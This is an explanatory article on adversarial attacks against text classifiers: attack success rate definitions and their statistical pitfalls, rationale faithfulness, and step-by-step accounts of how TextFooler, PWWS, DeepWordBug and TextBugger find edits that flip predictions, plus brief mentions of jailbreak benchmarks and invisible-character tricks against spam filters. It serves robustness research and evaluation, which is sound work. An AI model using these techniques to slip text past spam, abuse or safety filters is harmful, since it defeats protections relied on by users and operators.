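# Attack success rate, the robustness of text classifiers and the faithfulness of their rationales

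## What are an adversarial attack on a text classifier and a rationale?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories. Examples include spam filters and systems that screen online comments for abuse or sort reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones. People have been trying to fool such programs since the early 2000s, when spammers started to evade spam filters (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022, *TCAB*). An adversarial attack is a systematic search for a change to a text that makes the classifier get it wrong, although a human reader would still get it right. A classifier is robust to the extent that such changes do not alter its answer.

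A rationale is the part of a text that a person or program gives as the reason for the classifier's answer. Research on rationales and research on attacks developed largely separately, and they were connected fairly recently by the claim that robust classifiers also produce better rationales.

### What a text classifier outputs

The standard case is sentiment analysis, in which the classifier decides whether a text, often a film review, is positive or negative. The classifier is a function f that takes a sequence of words x and returns a label y. It computes a probability for each label, with the probabilities adding up to one, and returns the label with the highest probability. Asthana and colleagues give the sentence "the acting is amateurish", which a sentiment classifier labelled negative with a probability of 63.7%, leaving 36.3% for positive. To reverse the label, an attacker has to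 shift about fourteen percentage points from negative to positive.

Many of the classifiers in this literature build on BERT, a language model that Google researchers introduced in 2018. The model first learns from unlabelled text, using the words to the left and right of each position. Developers then add just one output layer and fine-tune the model, training it further on labelled examples of the task (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018, *BERT*). A large language model (LLM) is usually much bigger and, unlike BERT, generates text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, after training on vast quantities of data. It can also serve as a classifier if the user asks it for the label.

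Results on BERT are still relevant, even though the model is old by the standards of the field. *It's All in The [MASK]* (2025) notes that fine-tuned BERT-type models can match LLMs with a hundred times as many parameters on text classification. *Do BERT-Like Bidirectional Models Still Perform Better on Text Classification* (2025) found them more suitable for most of the classification tasks it tested, partly because they need less computation. LLMs have improved a good deal since those comparisons, so BERT-type models have probably kept more of their advantage in computation than in accuracy.

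### Adversarial examples in images and in text

Adversarial examples came to text from image recognition, where research in 2013 showed that a small, well-chosen change to a picture could make a neural network misclassify it. *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, the introduction to TextAttack, an open-source library of attacks for natural language processing (NLP), illustrates this with a photograph of a pig. The classifier labels the photograph correctly at first, but after someone adds a faint layer of calculated noise, it labels the pig an airliner with extremely high confidence. A person sees no difference between the two pictures.

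This works because an image is a grid of numbers, and an attacker can change each number by an amount too small to see. Text is made of discrete characters, so an attacker cannot change a word like "amateurish" by a similarly small amount. Any edit changes at least one character, and a reader who compares the two versions can usually see the difference.

Character encoding allows an exception to the rule. Some characters do not show on a screen, and others look identical to ordinary letters but have a different code. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) used both kinds against spam detectors for text messages and checked that the altered messages survived transmission and looked the same on Android and iOS phones. Such changes are a real threat to spam filters. But most attacks in the research literature make changes that a reader could notice, so they need another standard for what counts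 as a small change.

TextAttack divides attacks by the standard they adopt. Some aim at visual similarity, changing only a few characters so that the new text looks almost like the old one. In the example from Asthana and colleagues, changing "amateurish" to "amateirish" switched the classifier's prediction from negative to positive, with a probability of 82.1%. Another attack method dropped a letter to make "aateurish", and the probability of positive was 91.2%. In both cases the classifier gave the wrong label a higher probability than it had given the correct one. Some researchers argue that a spellchecker, or a model trained to repair such typos, removes much of the danger.

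Other attacks aim at semantic similarity. They replace words with synonyms or near-synonyms, so that the new text reads as a paraphrase of the original. Spelling correction does not stop these attacks, because every word is spelled correctly. They are harder for the attacker, however, because a program has to check whether the meaning has survived. Typically, a second language model scores how similar the two texts are, and the attack discards any candidate that scores too low. A rule that an altered text must satisfy to count as valid is called a constraint.

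In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras show a typo attack and a synonym attack on the same film review, which praises "the kind of social texture and realism" that American teen comedies lack. The typo attack changed only "graced" to "gaced". The synonym attack changed "graced" to "complied", "realism" to "lifelike" and "american teen" to "usa childish". A reader would probably blame the first version on careless typing. The second looks far stranger even though it is made of real words, so a semantic attack is not always subtler than a typo attack.

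Whether the strangeness matters depends on what the attacker wants. Someone trying to get an insult past a content filter may not mind if readers notice odd spelling, as long as they understand the insult. Someone sending a phishing email has to get it past the filter and also convince the reader that it is genuine. Tonni and colleagues therefore treat suspiciousness, the degree to which a reader suspects that a machine has altered the text, as separate from whether the change is visible.

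An attacker looks for a text x′ close to x such that f(x′) ≠ f(x). Whatever the kind of attack, a changed answer is an error only if the correct answer has stayed the same. Asthana and colleagues report a case in which the correct answer changed too. A third attack method replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic", and the classifier switched from negative to positive. "The acting is enthusiastic" is a favourable remark, so the classifier was right to switch, although an automatic count records the attack as a success. An adversarial example in the proper sense is an input that someone has altered or built on purpose so that a model gets it wrong while a human would still give the right answer. Most attacks on classifiers start from an existing text that the model already handles correctly, but, as TextAttack points out, one can also write a misleading input from scratch.

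### What the attacker can see

An attack method is a procedure that searches for adversarial examples against a given classifier, called the target model (many papers call it the victim model). The attacker can search in different ways depending on how much of the target model they can see.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, including its architecture and parameters. The attacker can therefore compute gradients, the derivatives of the model's error with respect to its input, which indicate which changes would increase the error fastest. HotFlip, a 2018 attack, uses gradients to choose its character changes. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, consider white-box access impractical in most real situations but valuable for internal testing, where the testers own the model.

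Outsiders can usually only send a text to the model and read the reply, which researchers call a query. In what Liu and colleagues call the soft-label setting, the reply includes the class probabilities. The attacker can then change one word of "the acting is amateurish" and see whether the 63.7% goes up or down. Even a change that doesn't flip the label can move the probability in the right direction, and the next change can build on it. TextFooler, a synonym attack that researchers very often use for comparison, relies on these probabilities.

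Under hard-label access, the attacker sees only the predicted label. Most small changes to the text leave that label unchanged, so the attacker cannot tell a change that almost worked from one that didn't help. Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PivotAttack*, consider this setting the most restrictive and the most realistic. In this setting, they attacked older classifiers and LLMs, including a small version of Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3.

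Liu and colleagues study an attacker with even less access, who cannot query the target model while searching. This attacker assembles several substitute models, looks for altered texts that fool them, and submits a selection of those texts to the target in the hope that they fool it too. They count this transfer attack as successful if any text in the selection works. Such transfer is plausible because text classifiers have become less diverse, which Asthana and colleagues attribute to shared architectures and pretrained models. Two classifiers that both started out as BERT may well share weaknesses.

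The terms for types of attack are unsettled. Asthana and colleagues sort attacks into white-box, gray-box and black-box, and they call TextFooler black-box and DeepWordBug, a typo attack, gray-box. Liu and colleagues list both as soft-label attacks. It is safer to describe an attack by the information it used than to rely on the box categories. More information can only help a competent attacker, so withstanding an attacker who sees only the predicted labels is an easier test for a classifier than withstanding one who has the gradients.

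### Rationales

The rationales at issue here are extractive, meaning that they consist of words taken from the input itself. Li, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness for Joint Text Classification and Rationale Extraction*, give a comment on a film, with the label positive. With its rationale in bold it reads:

> titanic is **so close to being the perfect movie**

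We can write the rationale as a string of digits, one per word, with a 1 for each word in the rationale and a 0 for every other word. Here the string is 001111111.

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, set two conditions for a rationale. It must be short and coherent enough for a person to understand, and it must be sufficient, meaning that a model that sees only the selected words makes nearly the same prediction as it would from the whole text. In their example, a beer review gives five stars for look and four for smell. The rationale for the look rating is the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" and excludes the remarks on the aroma of caramel. A sufficient rationale need not be complete, because if a review makes six separate complaints, any one may be enough to justify a negative label.

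Human annotators can mark rationales, and *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) collects seven datasets with such marks, including one of film reviews. Some models select a rationale as part of their normal operation. For other models, an attribution method can score each input token by its influence on the prediction, for example by deleting the token and measuring how much the output changes. The highest-scoring tokens then serve as the rationale. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls all of these highlight explanations.

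### Faithfulness and plausibility

A rationale is plausible if it agrees with what a human would mark as the reason, and faithful if it reflects what the model used to reach its prediction. Suppose that most reviews mentioning a DVD in the training data happened to be negative, and that a classifier learned this association. It then labels the review "The acting is amateurish. I watched it on DVD." as negative because of the word "DVD". A rationale that marks the first sentence is plausible but unfaithful, while one that marks "DVD" is faithful, though most readers would think the classifier or the rationale was malfunctioning.

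Plausibility is easier to measure than faithfulness because people largely agree on where the reasons in a text lie. On the film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared annotators' marks with the majority view and obtained a Cohen's kappa of about 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It is therefore reasonable to score a model's rationale by its overlap with human marks. But DeYoung and colleagues point out that a high overlap does not establish that the model relied on those words.

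Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, draw the stricter conclusion that human judgement should have no part in measuring faithfulness. People cannot tell whether a rationale is faithful by looking at it, because they would have to know how the model reached its answer, and anyone who knew that would not need the rationale. Showing that people work better with the explanations than without them does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Tests of faithfulness therefore have to intervene on the model, for instance by removing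 the words in the rationale and checking whether the prediction changes.

The distinction matters in practice because an unfaithful rationale does most harm when it is plausible. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and assumes that the explanation describes how the program reached that prediction. They also argue that faithfulness should be judged by degree, for a given model and task. Any explanation simplifies the process it describes, so a critic can always find some input on which the two differ.

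Adversarial attacks can expose a gap between the stated reason for a classifier's answer and the real one. Li and colleagues changed names and numbers in a favourable review of the film *The Saint Takes Over*. George Sanders became Halo Sanders, and 1940 became 988. The words that human annotators had marked as the rationale stayed in place, and the review still called the film very enjoyable. A BERT classifier nevertheless went from 100% positive to 80% negative, so the marked words alone cannot have produced its first answer.

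Li and colleagues argue from cases like this that nobody should trust a model's explanations if small changes to the input can change its prediction, and they present evidence that robust models lead to "better rationales". "Better" could mean closer to what people would mark or closer to what the model used, and the two need not improve together. In a controlled experiment, apparently on image classifiers, *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) found that the faithfulness of explanations could not be inferred from either robustness or plausibility. One training method made models more robust but their explanations less faithful. However, that experiment tested robustness to a misleading shortcut in the data, and text classifiers under attack may behave differently.

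Researchers usually express a classifier's robustness as an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that succeed. One question is how well this rate measures robustness. The other is whether a classifier's rationales become more faithful as it becomes more robust, or only more plausible.

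## How is an attack success rate calculated?

To calculate an attack success rate (ASR), a tester first runs the classifier on a set of labelled texts and excludes those it gets wrong, because it already makes the error the attacker wants. The tester then attacks each remaining text by searching for a valid change that makes the classifier's answer wrong. The ASR is the share of these attacks that succeed.

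### The formula

The rate also follows from two accuracies. Let A be the share of all the texts that the classifier gets right before the attack. Let R be the share that it gets right both before and after, which researchers call the after-attack accuracy. The attack could have overturned A and did overturn A − R, so

ASR = (A − R) / A = 1 − R / A

TextAttack's introduction describes a run of DeepWordBug, the typo attack, on 200 film reviews. The target model was an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads a text one word at a time. It misclassified 43 reviews before the attack, so A was 157/200, or 78.5%. The attack succeeded on 128 of the other 157 reviews and failed on 29. The ASR was therefore 128/157, or 81.5%, and the after-attack accuracy was 29/200, or 14.5%. The formula gives the same result, since (78.5 − 14.5)/78.5 is 81.5%.

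The attack success rate excludes texts that the classifier got wrong before the attack, so that its ordinary errors don't count as successful attacks. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) gives this reason for the same restriction. After-attack accuracy, R, reflects both ordinary errors and successful attacks. Rearranging the formula gives R = A × (1 − ASR), so R can be low because the classifier was inaccurate before the attack, because it is easy to attack, or both.

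### Definitions that give other numbers

*TextDecepter* (Saxena, 2020), which presents an attack that sees only the predicted labels, instead defines the success rate as the difference A − R. On the TextAttack run, that would be 64 points. The difference can never exceed A, so a mediocre classifier looks harder to attack merely because it has fewer correct answers to lose. Saxena reports a success rate above 50% against every model tested. For a classifier that starts at 86% accuracy, a drop of 50 points is an ASR of 58% under the standard formula, so Saxena's definition makes the attack look less successful.

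Definitions can also shift within a paper. In *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks*, Meng, Dong and colleagues (2021) first describe the ASR as the rate at which an attack fools the model "on all test examples". In their experiments, they count only the texts that the model classified correctly, so that its accuracy on unaltered texts does not confound the results. Taken literally, the first definition would give the TextAttack run an ASR of 128/200, or 64%. If the 43 reviews that the model misclassified before the attack also count as fooled, the ASR rises to 171/200, or 85.5%.

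Dividing by the total number of texts is defensible if the tester also reports the error rate without an attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) does this for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make an LLM produce content it should refuse to produce. Its ASR is the share of all responses under attack that break the rules, and it reports this alongside the share that break them without an attack. For the film reviews, the equivalent figures would be 85.5% under attack and 21.5% without.

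The same run can therefore be reported as 64%, 81.5% or 85.5%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that definitions of the ASR in the jailbreak literature were frequently ambiguous and that the published code often left out the calculation. For text classifiers, readers can usually get around the problem easily by calculating the standard rate themselves when a paper gives A and R.

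### When the two figures disagree

The ASR and the after-attack accuracy can rank two classifiers in opposite orders. If one classifier gets 95 of 100 texts right before the attack and 19 of those right after it, its ASR is 76/95, or 80%. If a second gets 60 right before and 18 of those right after, its ASR is 42/60, or 70%. The second has the lower, and so better, ASR, but the first classifies more texts correctly both before the attack (95 against 60) and after it (19 against 18).

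ASR and after-attack accuracy also disagree in published results. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the library, compared an ordinary LSTM with one adversarially trained on texts that TextFooler had altered. The training cut accuracy on unaltered texts from 77.3% to 61.9%. A different attack, which makes typing errors, reduced accuracy to 59.0% for the ordinary model and 52.6% for the adversarially trained one, implying ASRs of about 24% and 15%. The adversarially trained model was therefore more robust by ASR but less robust by after-attack accuracy. The measures disagreed in the same way under HotFlip. Under DeepWordBug, both favoured the adversarially trained model, which kept an accuracy of 40.1% against the ordinary model's 23.5%.

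The ASR may have fallen partly because different texts were counted. The retrained model misclassified about 15 more texts in every hundred before any attack. If many of those were borderline texts that an attack would easily have flipped, dropping them from the denominator lowers the ASR without making any text harder to attack.

Neither ASR nor after-attack accuracy is enough without A. For example, a classifier that ignores the text and always answers "positive" is useless, but its ASR is 0% because no attack can change its answer. On a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, it is right half the time, so its after-attack accuracy is 50%, far above the 14.5% of the LSTM in the TextAttack run.

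The better figure depends on the question. The operator of a spam filter who expects attacks on every message needs R, which measures how many answers will still be right. A researcher who wants to know whether a training method makes correct answers harder to overturn should use the ASR, preferably calculated only on the texts that both classifiers got right, so that the two rates have the same denominator. In reading comprehension, where an answer can be partly right, researchers usually report an average score on the altered texts instead.

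### Words changed, similarity and queries

Two attacks with the same ASR can differ greatly in how much they alter the text and how many queries they need. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), which introduced TextFooler, therefore reports the share of words changed, a score for similarity of meaning and the number of queries, as well as accuracy before and after the attack. The table gives its results for BERT on three datasets, with an ASR calculated from the two accuracies.

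| | Short film reviews (MR) | Long film reviews (IMDB) | News topics (AG's News) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the attack | 86.0% | 90.9% | 94.2% |
| After-attack accuracy | 11.5% | 13.6% | 12.5% |
| ASR | 86.6% | 85.0% | 86.7% |
| Words changed | 16.7% | 6.1% | 22.0% |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Queries | 166 | 1,134 | 357 |
| Average length in words | 20 | 215 | 43 |

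The three success rates lie within two points of each other, but TextFooler altered some texts much more than others to achieve them. It changed about one word in sixteen in the long reviews and more than one in five in the news items, where the similarity score was also much lower. A program calculates this score by turning each text into a list of numbers and comparing the lists, with values near 1 for texts close in meaning. When the score is low, some of the altered texts may no longer deserve the original label.

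The share of words changed should be interpreted alongside the length of the text, since 6% of a long review is about 13 words, while 17% of a short one is only three or four. The percentage is a better guide to how different the whole text looks, and the number of changed words is a better guide to how many separate edits the attack had to find.

The number of queries measures the attacker's effort. It rises with the length of the text, partly because TextFooler tests the effect of every word before it replaces any. A researcher who owns the model can easily make over a thousand queries for one review, but a public service could notice such an attack or block it by limiting how often each user may query the model. A high ASR at 1,134 queries is therefore less alarming for a real system than the same rate at 30.

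The average number of queries also depends on which attacks are included. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025), a benchmark of defences for text classifiers, averages over successful attacks only, which can make a robust classifier look easier to attack than it is. Suppose an attack beats one classifier on 90 of 100 texts with an average of 60 queries, and beats another only on the 20 easiest texts with an average of 25. The second classifier is much harder to attack, but its average is lower because it excludes the texts on which the attack failed.

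The share of words changed has the same weakness. Meng and colleagues treat a higher share as a sign of robustness, since the attack had to replace more words to fool the model. But if a defence stops every attack that needs many changes, only those that need few still succeed, so the share can fall as the model improves. Comparing the averages on texts where the attack fooled both classifiers would be safer, as would including the queries used in failed attacks.

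In the TextAttack run, the attack changed an average of 15.5% of the words, about three in a review of average length, and used an average of 32.7 queries. TextAttack describes these as averages over "the 157 successful attacks", but 157 attacks were attempted and only 128 succeeded, so it is unclear which attacks the averages cover.

### Sampling error

The 81.5% in that run comes from 157 attacks, and a different sample of reviews would have given a somewhat different figure. The 95% Wilson score interval runs from about 75% to 87%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends this method, among others, for small tests.

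The more familiar interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n the number of attacks. In simulations with n = 100, Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals of this kind, which should contain the true value 95% of the time, did so only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails when the observed rate is 0% or 100%. If an attack fails on all of 20 texts, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the attack is certain never to work. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 0% to 16%.

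An evaluation can easily end up with a small sample, because each attack requires many queries. The example commands on TextAttack's package page attack 100 texts or just 20. They demonstrate the software, but anyone who copied them for an evaluation would get imprecise results. With an observed ASR of 80%, the interval is about 58% to 92% for 20 attacks, 71% to 87% for 100, and 77% to 82% for 1,000. The sample size here is the number of texts attacked, which is smaller than the number sampled whenever the classifier misclassifies some texts before any attack.

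Finding no successes means little unless the test is large enough. Kaur (2026) calculates the required size in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If the true success rate is 1%, a tester needs 299 independent attempts to bring the chance of seeing no successes below 5%.

The difference between two classifiers' ASRs is less precise than either ASR alone, because both carry error. If two classifiers have ASRs near 80%, each measured on its own sample of 157 attacks, a difference of less than about nine points could easily be due to chance. Bowyer and colleagues advise testing both models on the same items and comparing the results item by item, so that differences in item difficulty largely cancel out.

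### Repeated tries

A success rate also depends on how many tries the attacker gets at each text. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the example of a 1% chance per try, for which this probability is about 60% after 90 tries and 98% after 400.

An ordinary text classifier gives the same answer whenever it receives the same text, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating an identical query but can get extra chances in other ways. Some attack methods make random choices and can find a change on the second run that they missed on the first. Others, like the transfer attack of Liu and colleagues, submit several altered texts. Testers should therefore report how many runs or submissions each text received and how they combined the results. Captum,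 a software library for examining models, repeats attacks that involve chance and records the best, worst and average results. The worst result for the classifier is closest to what a persistent attacker could achieve, while the average indicates what to expect from a single run.

For a given average chance of success per try, repetition raises the success rate most when every text has the same chance. Suppose the average is 20%. If every text has a 20% chance, 49 tries on each will almost certainly succeed on all of them. But if the attack always works on a fifth of the texts and never on the rest, the rate after 49 tries is still 20%. Chouldechova and colleagues observed a milder version of this in an LLM. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% across most of the settings they tried, but the rate for the best of 49 responses rose with the randomness of the output.

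*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* points out that if an automatic check wrongly accepts some failures as successes, the chance of at least one false success grows with K in the same way. In text attacks, this risk comes from the checks that enforce the constraints. If a similarity check wrongly passes one bad candidate in a hundred, it will probably pass at least one when an attack tries 90 bad candidates.

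### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that together make a comparison of success rates meaningful. They were writing about attacks on generative AI, but their argument applies to any success rate.

Chouldechova and colleagues call the first condition conceptual coherence, which means that the two rates must estimate comparable quantities. In one published comparison of jailbreaks, the method with a reported ASR of 89% could use the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while the method with 31% had only one response. They liken this to comparing patients' survival after two years on one treatment with survival after three years on another. A larger sample would only measure the wrong difference more precisely. The equivalent mistake with text classifiers would be to compare an attack limited to 100 queries with one allowed thousands,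 or A − R in one paper with (A − R)/A in another.

The second condition is measurement validity, which means that each rate has to measure the quantity it is supposed to measure. One threat to validity is the choice of texts. A spammer has no reason to disguise a legitimate message, so attacks on legitimate messages are weak evidence of how well a filter resists spammers, even if those messages make up half the test set.

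Scoring errors can also distort the ASR. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of successes that the scorer labels correctly, and f the share of failures that it labels as successes. The expected ASR is then tα + f(1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the scorer is right 80% of the time on each. The measured ASR is 60% for one system and 46% for the other, because the scorer makes a different mix of errors on each. Using the same scorer for both systems, even one that is equally accurate on both, therefore does not guarantee that their ASRs are comparable.

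This problem also affects text classifiers, because an automatic count of changed labels can include edits that changed the correct answer too. When a classifier withstands small edits, the attack tends to make larger ones, which are more likely to change the meaning, so a larger share of the recorded successes may be false. The ASR would then understate how much more robust that classifier is than a fragile one.

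Two attack success rates may be valid and comparable but still not show which classifier is more robust. Kaur shows that if an attack has a 90% chance of success against both safe and unsafe systems, its result provides no evidence about which kind a system is. TextFooler's results were nearly this uninformative on the long film reviews, where it reduced the accuracy of two older kinds of classifier to 0.0% and 0.3%. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes plotting accuracy against the size of the change that the attack may make, instead of reporting a single figure. For text, that size could be the number of words replaced. Two classifiers may both have very low accuracy when the attacker can replace 20 words but differ clearly when the limit is two.

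## How do text attack methods find a change that flips the prediction?

Even a short text has too many possible variants for an attacker to test them all. If each of ten words in a review can stay the same or change to one of eight alternatives, the review has 9^10 variants, about 3.5 billion. An attack method therefore needs a way to propose changes, rules for discarding bad ones, and a strategy for choosing which of the rest to try on the target model.

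### The four components of an attack

Morris and colleagues built TextAttack on the observation that any attack on a language model can be split into a goal function, a transformation, a set of constraints and a search method.

The goal function runs the target model on a text, scores the result, and checks whether the attack has succeeded. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong label, and its score rises as the probability of the correct label falls. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label.

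The transformation takes a text and returns a list of altered versions, for example every version with one word replaced by a synonym. It does not depend on the goal or the constraints.

A constraint takes the current text and the list of altered versions, and accepts or rejects each version. Some constraints limit the damage to grammar or meaning, and others cap the number of words changed. Nearly all the attacks in TextAttack also bar changing a word twice or changing stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of").

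The search method starts with the goal function's result for the original text. It repeatedly gets altered versions that satisfy the constraints, scores them with the goal function and selects which to alter further. It stops when a version succeeds or there are no versions left to test, then returns the result for the text it ends with.

Constraints can let through poor candidates. TextAttack's package page lists eleven variants of "What I cannot create, I do not understand", all of which passed a check that the new word was close in meaning to the old one. They include "I do not fathom", which works, but also "What I cannot creations" and "What I significant create".

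TextAttack now includes 24 published attacks in this form. Many share most of their components, so it is easiest to learn one in detail and then see what the others change.

### TextFooler

TextFooler, by Jin and colleagues, first ranks the words of the text by importance and then replaces them in that order. To measure the importance of a word w, it deletes w from the text X and records how far the score of the correct label Y falls:

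I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)

If deleting a word changes the predicted label, TextFooler also adds the rise in the new label's score to the word's importance score, which moves the word up the ranking. It then drops stop words from the ranking. The stop list in TextAttack's version includes "not", "no" and "never", so the attack can't flip a prediction by changing those words.

Much of the attack's success depends on the ranking. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words in random order, BERT's accuracy on short film reviews fell only to 68.3%, compared with 11.5% when they followed the ranking.

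To find replacements, TextFooler uses a word embedding, which represents each word as a list of numbers (a vector). Words with similar uses have vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their similarity, and it is 1 when they point in the same direction. Ordinary embeddings are risky for this purpose because opposites often occur in the same contexts and so can have similar vectors. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) found that "better" could be the nearest neighbour of "worst". TextFooler uses vectors that other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together.

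For each word in the ranking, TextFooler then takes these steps:

1. It collects up to 50 of the nearest words in the embedding.
2. It keeps only those with the same part of speech as the original word.
3. It puts each remaining candidate into the text and discards those for which the new sentence is too far in meaning from the old one. The Universal Sentence Encoder supplies the sentence vectors for this comparison.
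4. It queries the target model with each version that is left. If any of them flips the label, TextFooler returns the one closest in meaning to the original. If none does, it keeps the replacement that lowers the correct label's score the most, as long as the score does fall, and goes on to the next word.

The attack fails if the words run out before the label flips.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier gives the invented review "The plot is dull and the acting is wooden" a score of 0.90 for negative, which is correct. TextFooler deletes each of the nine words in turn. Leaving aside the stop words, it gets these made-up results:

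| Deleted word | Score for negative | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| wooden | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| plot | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| acting | 0.88 | 0.02 |

TextFooler starts with "dull". Suppose the candidates from the embedding are "dulls", "blunt", "boring", "uninspired" and "drab". The part-of-speech filter removes "dulls", and the sentence check removes "blunt" because a blunt plot is different from a dull one. Querying the classifier with the other three gives scores of 0.93 for "boring", 0.74 for "uninspired" and 0.66 for "drab". All are above 0.5, so the label is still negative, and TextFooler keeps "drab" because it gives the lowest score.

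The next word is "wooden". TextFooler rejects the candidate "timber" because it is a noun. With "drab" already in place, the score is 0.58 for "rigid", 0.47 for "stiff" and 0.44 for "stilted". The last two flip the label to positive. "Stilted" lowers the score further, but TextFooler chooses "stiff" if the sentence encoder rates it closer to the original. The result would then be "The plot is drab and the acting is stiff", which readers would still call negative.

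The attack took 16 queries: one for the original, nine for the deletions and three for each replaced word. It never tried a replacement for "plot" or "acting".

### TextFooler's paper and its code

The code that researchers run can differ from the published description. Jin and colleagues give 0.7 as the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement, but TextAttack's developers found that the released code used 0.5. They also found an error that made the sentence check much stricter. The code didn't divide the angle between the two sentence vectors by π, so a threshold of 0.5 allows an angle of only about 29 degrees instead of 90.

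Two other details make the sentence check looser. The algorithm compares each new version with the previous one, not with the original, so small shifts in meaning can add up to a large one. TextAttack's implementation also makes the comparison over a window of 15 words and skips it for shorter texts, so the nine-word review above would get no sentence check.

### PWWS

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) introduced the PWWS attack. PWWS differs from TextFooler mainly in where it gets its synonyms and how it orders the words.

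PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database of English. WordNet lists the same synonyms for a word wherever the word appears, as *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data* (2022) notes, so the list may include synonyms for a sense that the text doesn't use. PWWS doesn't check the sentence to catch them.

TextFooler's ranking depends only on how much the original word matters. A word may matter a great deal and yet have no useful synonym. PWWS therefore tests all the synonyms of every word before it changes anything. For each word it records the synonym that lowers the correct label's score the most, and the size of that fall, ΔP. It also calculates the word's saliency S, the fall in the score when a marker for an unknown word takes the word's place. It then sorts the words by

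H = softmax(S) × ΔP

where the softmax turns the saliencies into positive weights that add up to one. Finally, it makes the recorded replacements in that order until the label flips.

Suppose the saliencies in the example equal the importance scores in the table, and WordNet gives the same candidates. The best replacement for "dull" is "drab", with a ΔP of 0.24. The best replacement for "wooden" is "stilted", which on its own lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.60, a ΔP of 0.30. The softmax gives "dull" only about 1.09 times the weight of "wooden", because e^(0.28 − 0.19) ≈ 1.09. "Wooden" therefore has the higher H, so PWWS starts with it, while TextFooler started with "dull".

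Two saliencies in the same text can't differ by more than 1, so their weights can't differ by more than a factor of e, about 2.7. The falls in score, ΔP, can differ by a much larger factor, so they usually influence the order more.

Ren and colleagues compared PWWS with an attack that picked the same synonyms but ordered the words by saliency alone. On long film reviews, PWWS replaced 3.8% of words instead of 14.4% when attacking one classifier, and 3.4% instead of 4.7% when attacking another. A better order can therefore avoid many edits, but the number depends on the target model.

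The original PWWS also swaps names. For instance, it replaces a place name with the place name that appears most often in texts from other classes. TextAttack leaves this step out because it requires a labelled collection of texts, so results for "PWWS" can refer to two slightly different attacks.

### Character edits

*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) presents DeepWordBug, which also ranks words before editing them but misspells them instead of replacing them. It swaps two neighbouring letters ("Team" becomes "Taem"), substitutes a letter ("Texm"), deletes one ("Tem") or inserts one ("Tezam").

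Misspelling works because many classifiers look words up in a fixed dictionary. Almost no misspellings are in the dictionary, so the classifier represents them all with a single "unknown" vector and loses the information in the word. BERT instead breaks an unfamiliar word into shorter fragments, but the fragments of "amateirish" also differ from what the model learned to associate with "amateurish".

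Gao and colleagues propose several ways to rank words. One replaces each word with the unknown marker, as PWWS does. Another suits models that read from left to right. In "This is definitely my favorite restaurant", it scores "favorite" by how much the output changes between "This is definitely my" and "This is definitely my favorite". This score ignores the words that follow, so Gao and colleagues also compare "favorite restaurant" with "restaurant" and combine the two scores. The main constraint is on edit distance, the number of single-character changes between the old text and the new. TextAttack caps it at 30.

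TextBugger combines character edits with word replacement. It generates five versions of each important word, such as "folish", "fo0lish" (with a zero) and "silly" for "foolish", and keeps the one that lowers the correct label's score the most. An attacker with full access to the model ranks the words by gradient. Without that access, TextBugger ranks sentences first to save queries, since Li and colleagues reason that most sentences in a review describe facts and only a few carry the opinion. It submits each sentence on its own, drops those that don't receive the same label as the whole document, and looks for important words in the remaining sentences, starting with the highest-scoring one.

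### Candidates from a language model

Replacements taken from an embedding or a thesaurus don't depend on the rest of the sentence. A masked language model such as BERT can propose words that fit the context, because it is trained to fill in hidden words. *BAE* (2020) and *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) both use BERT in this way. The classifier that BERT-Attack targets is often itself a fine-tuned BERT. BAE can also insert new words next to existing ones, as *Breaking BERT* (2025) describes.

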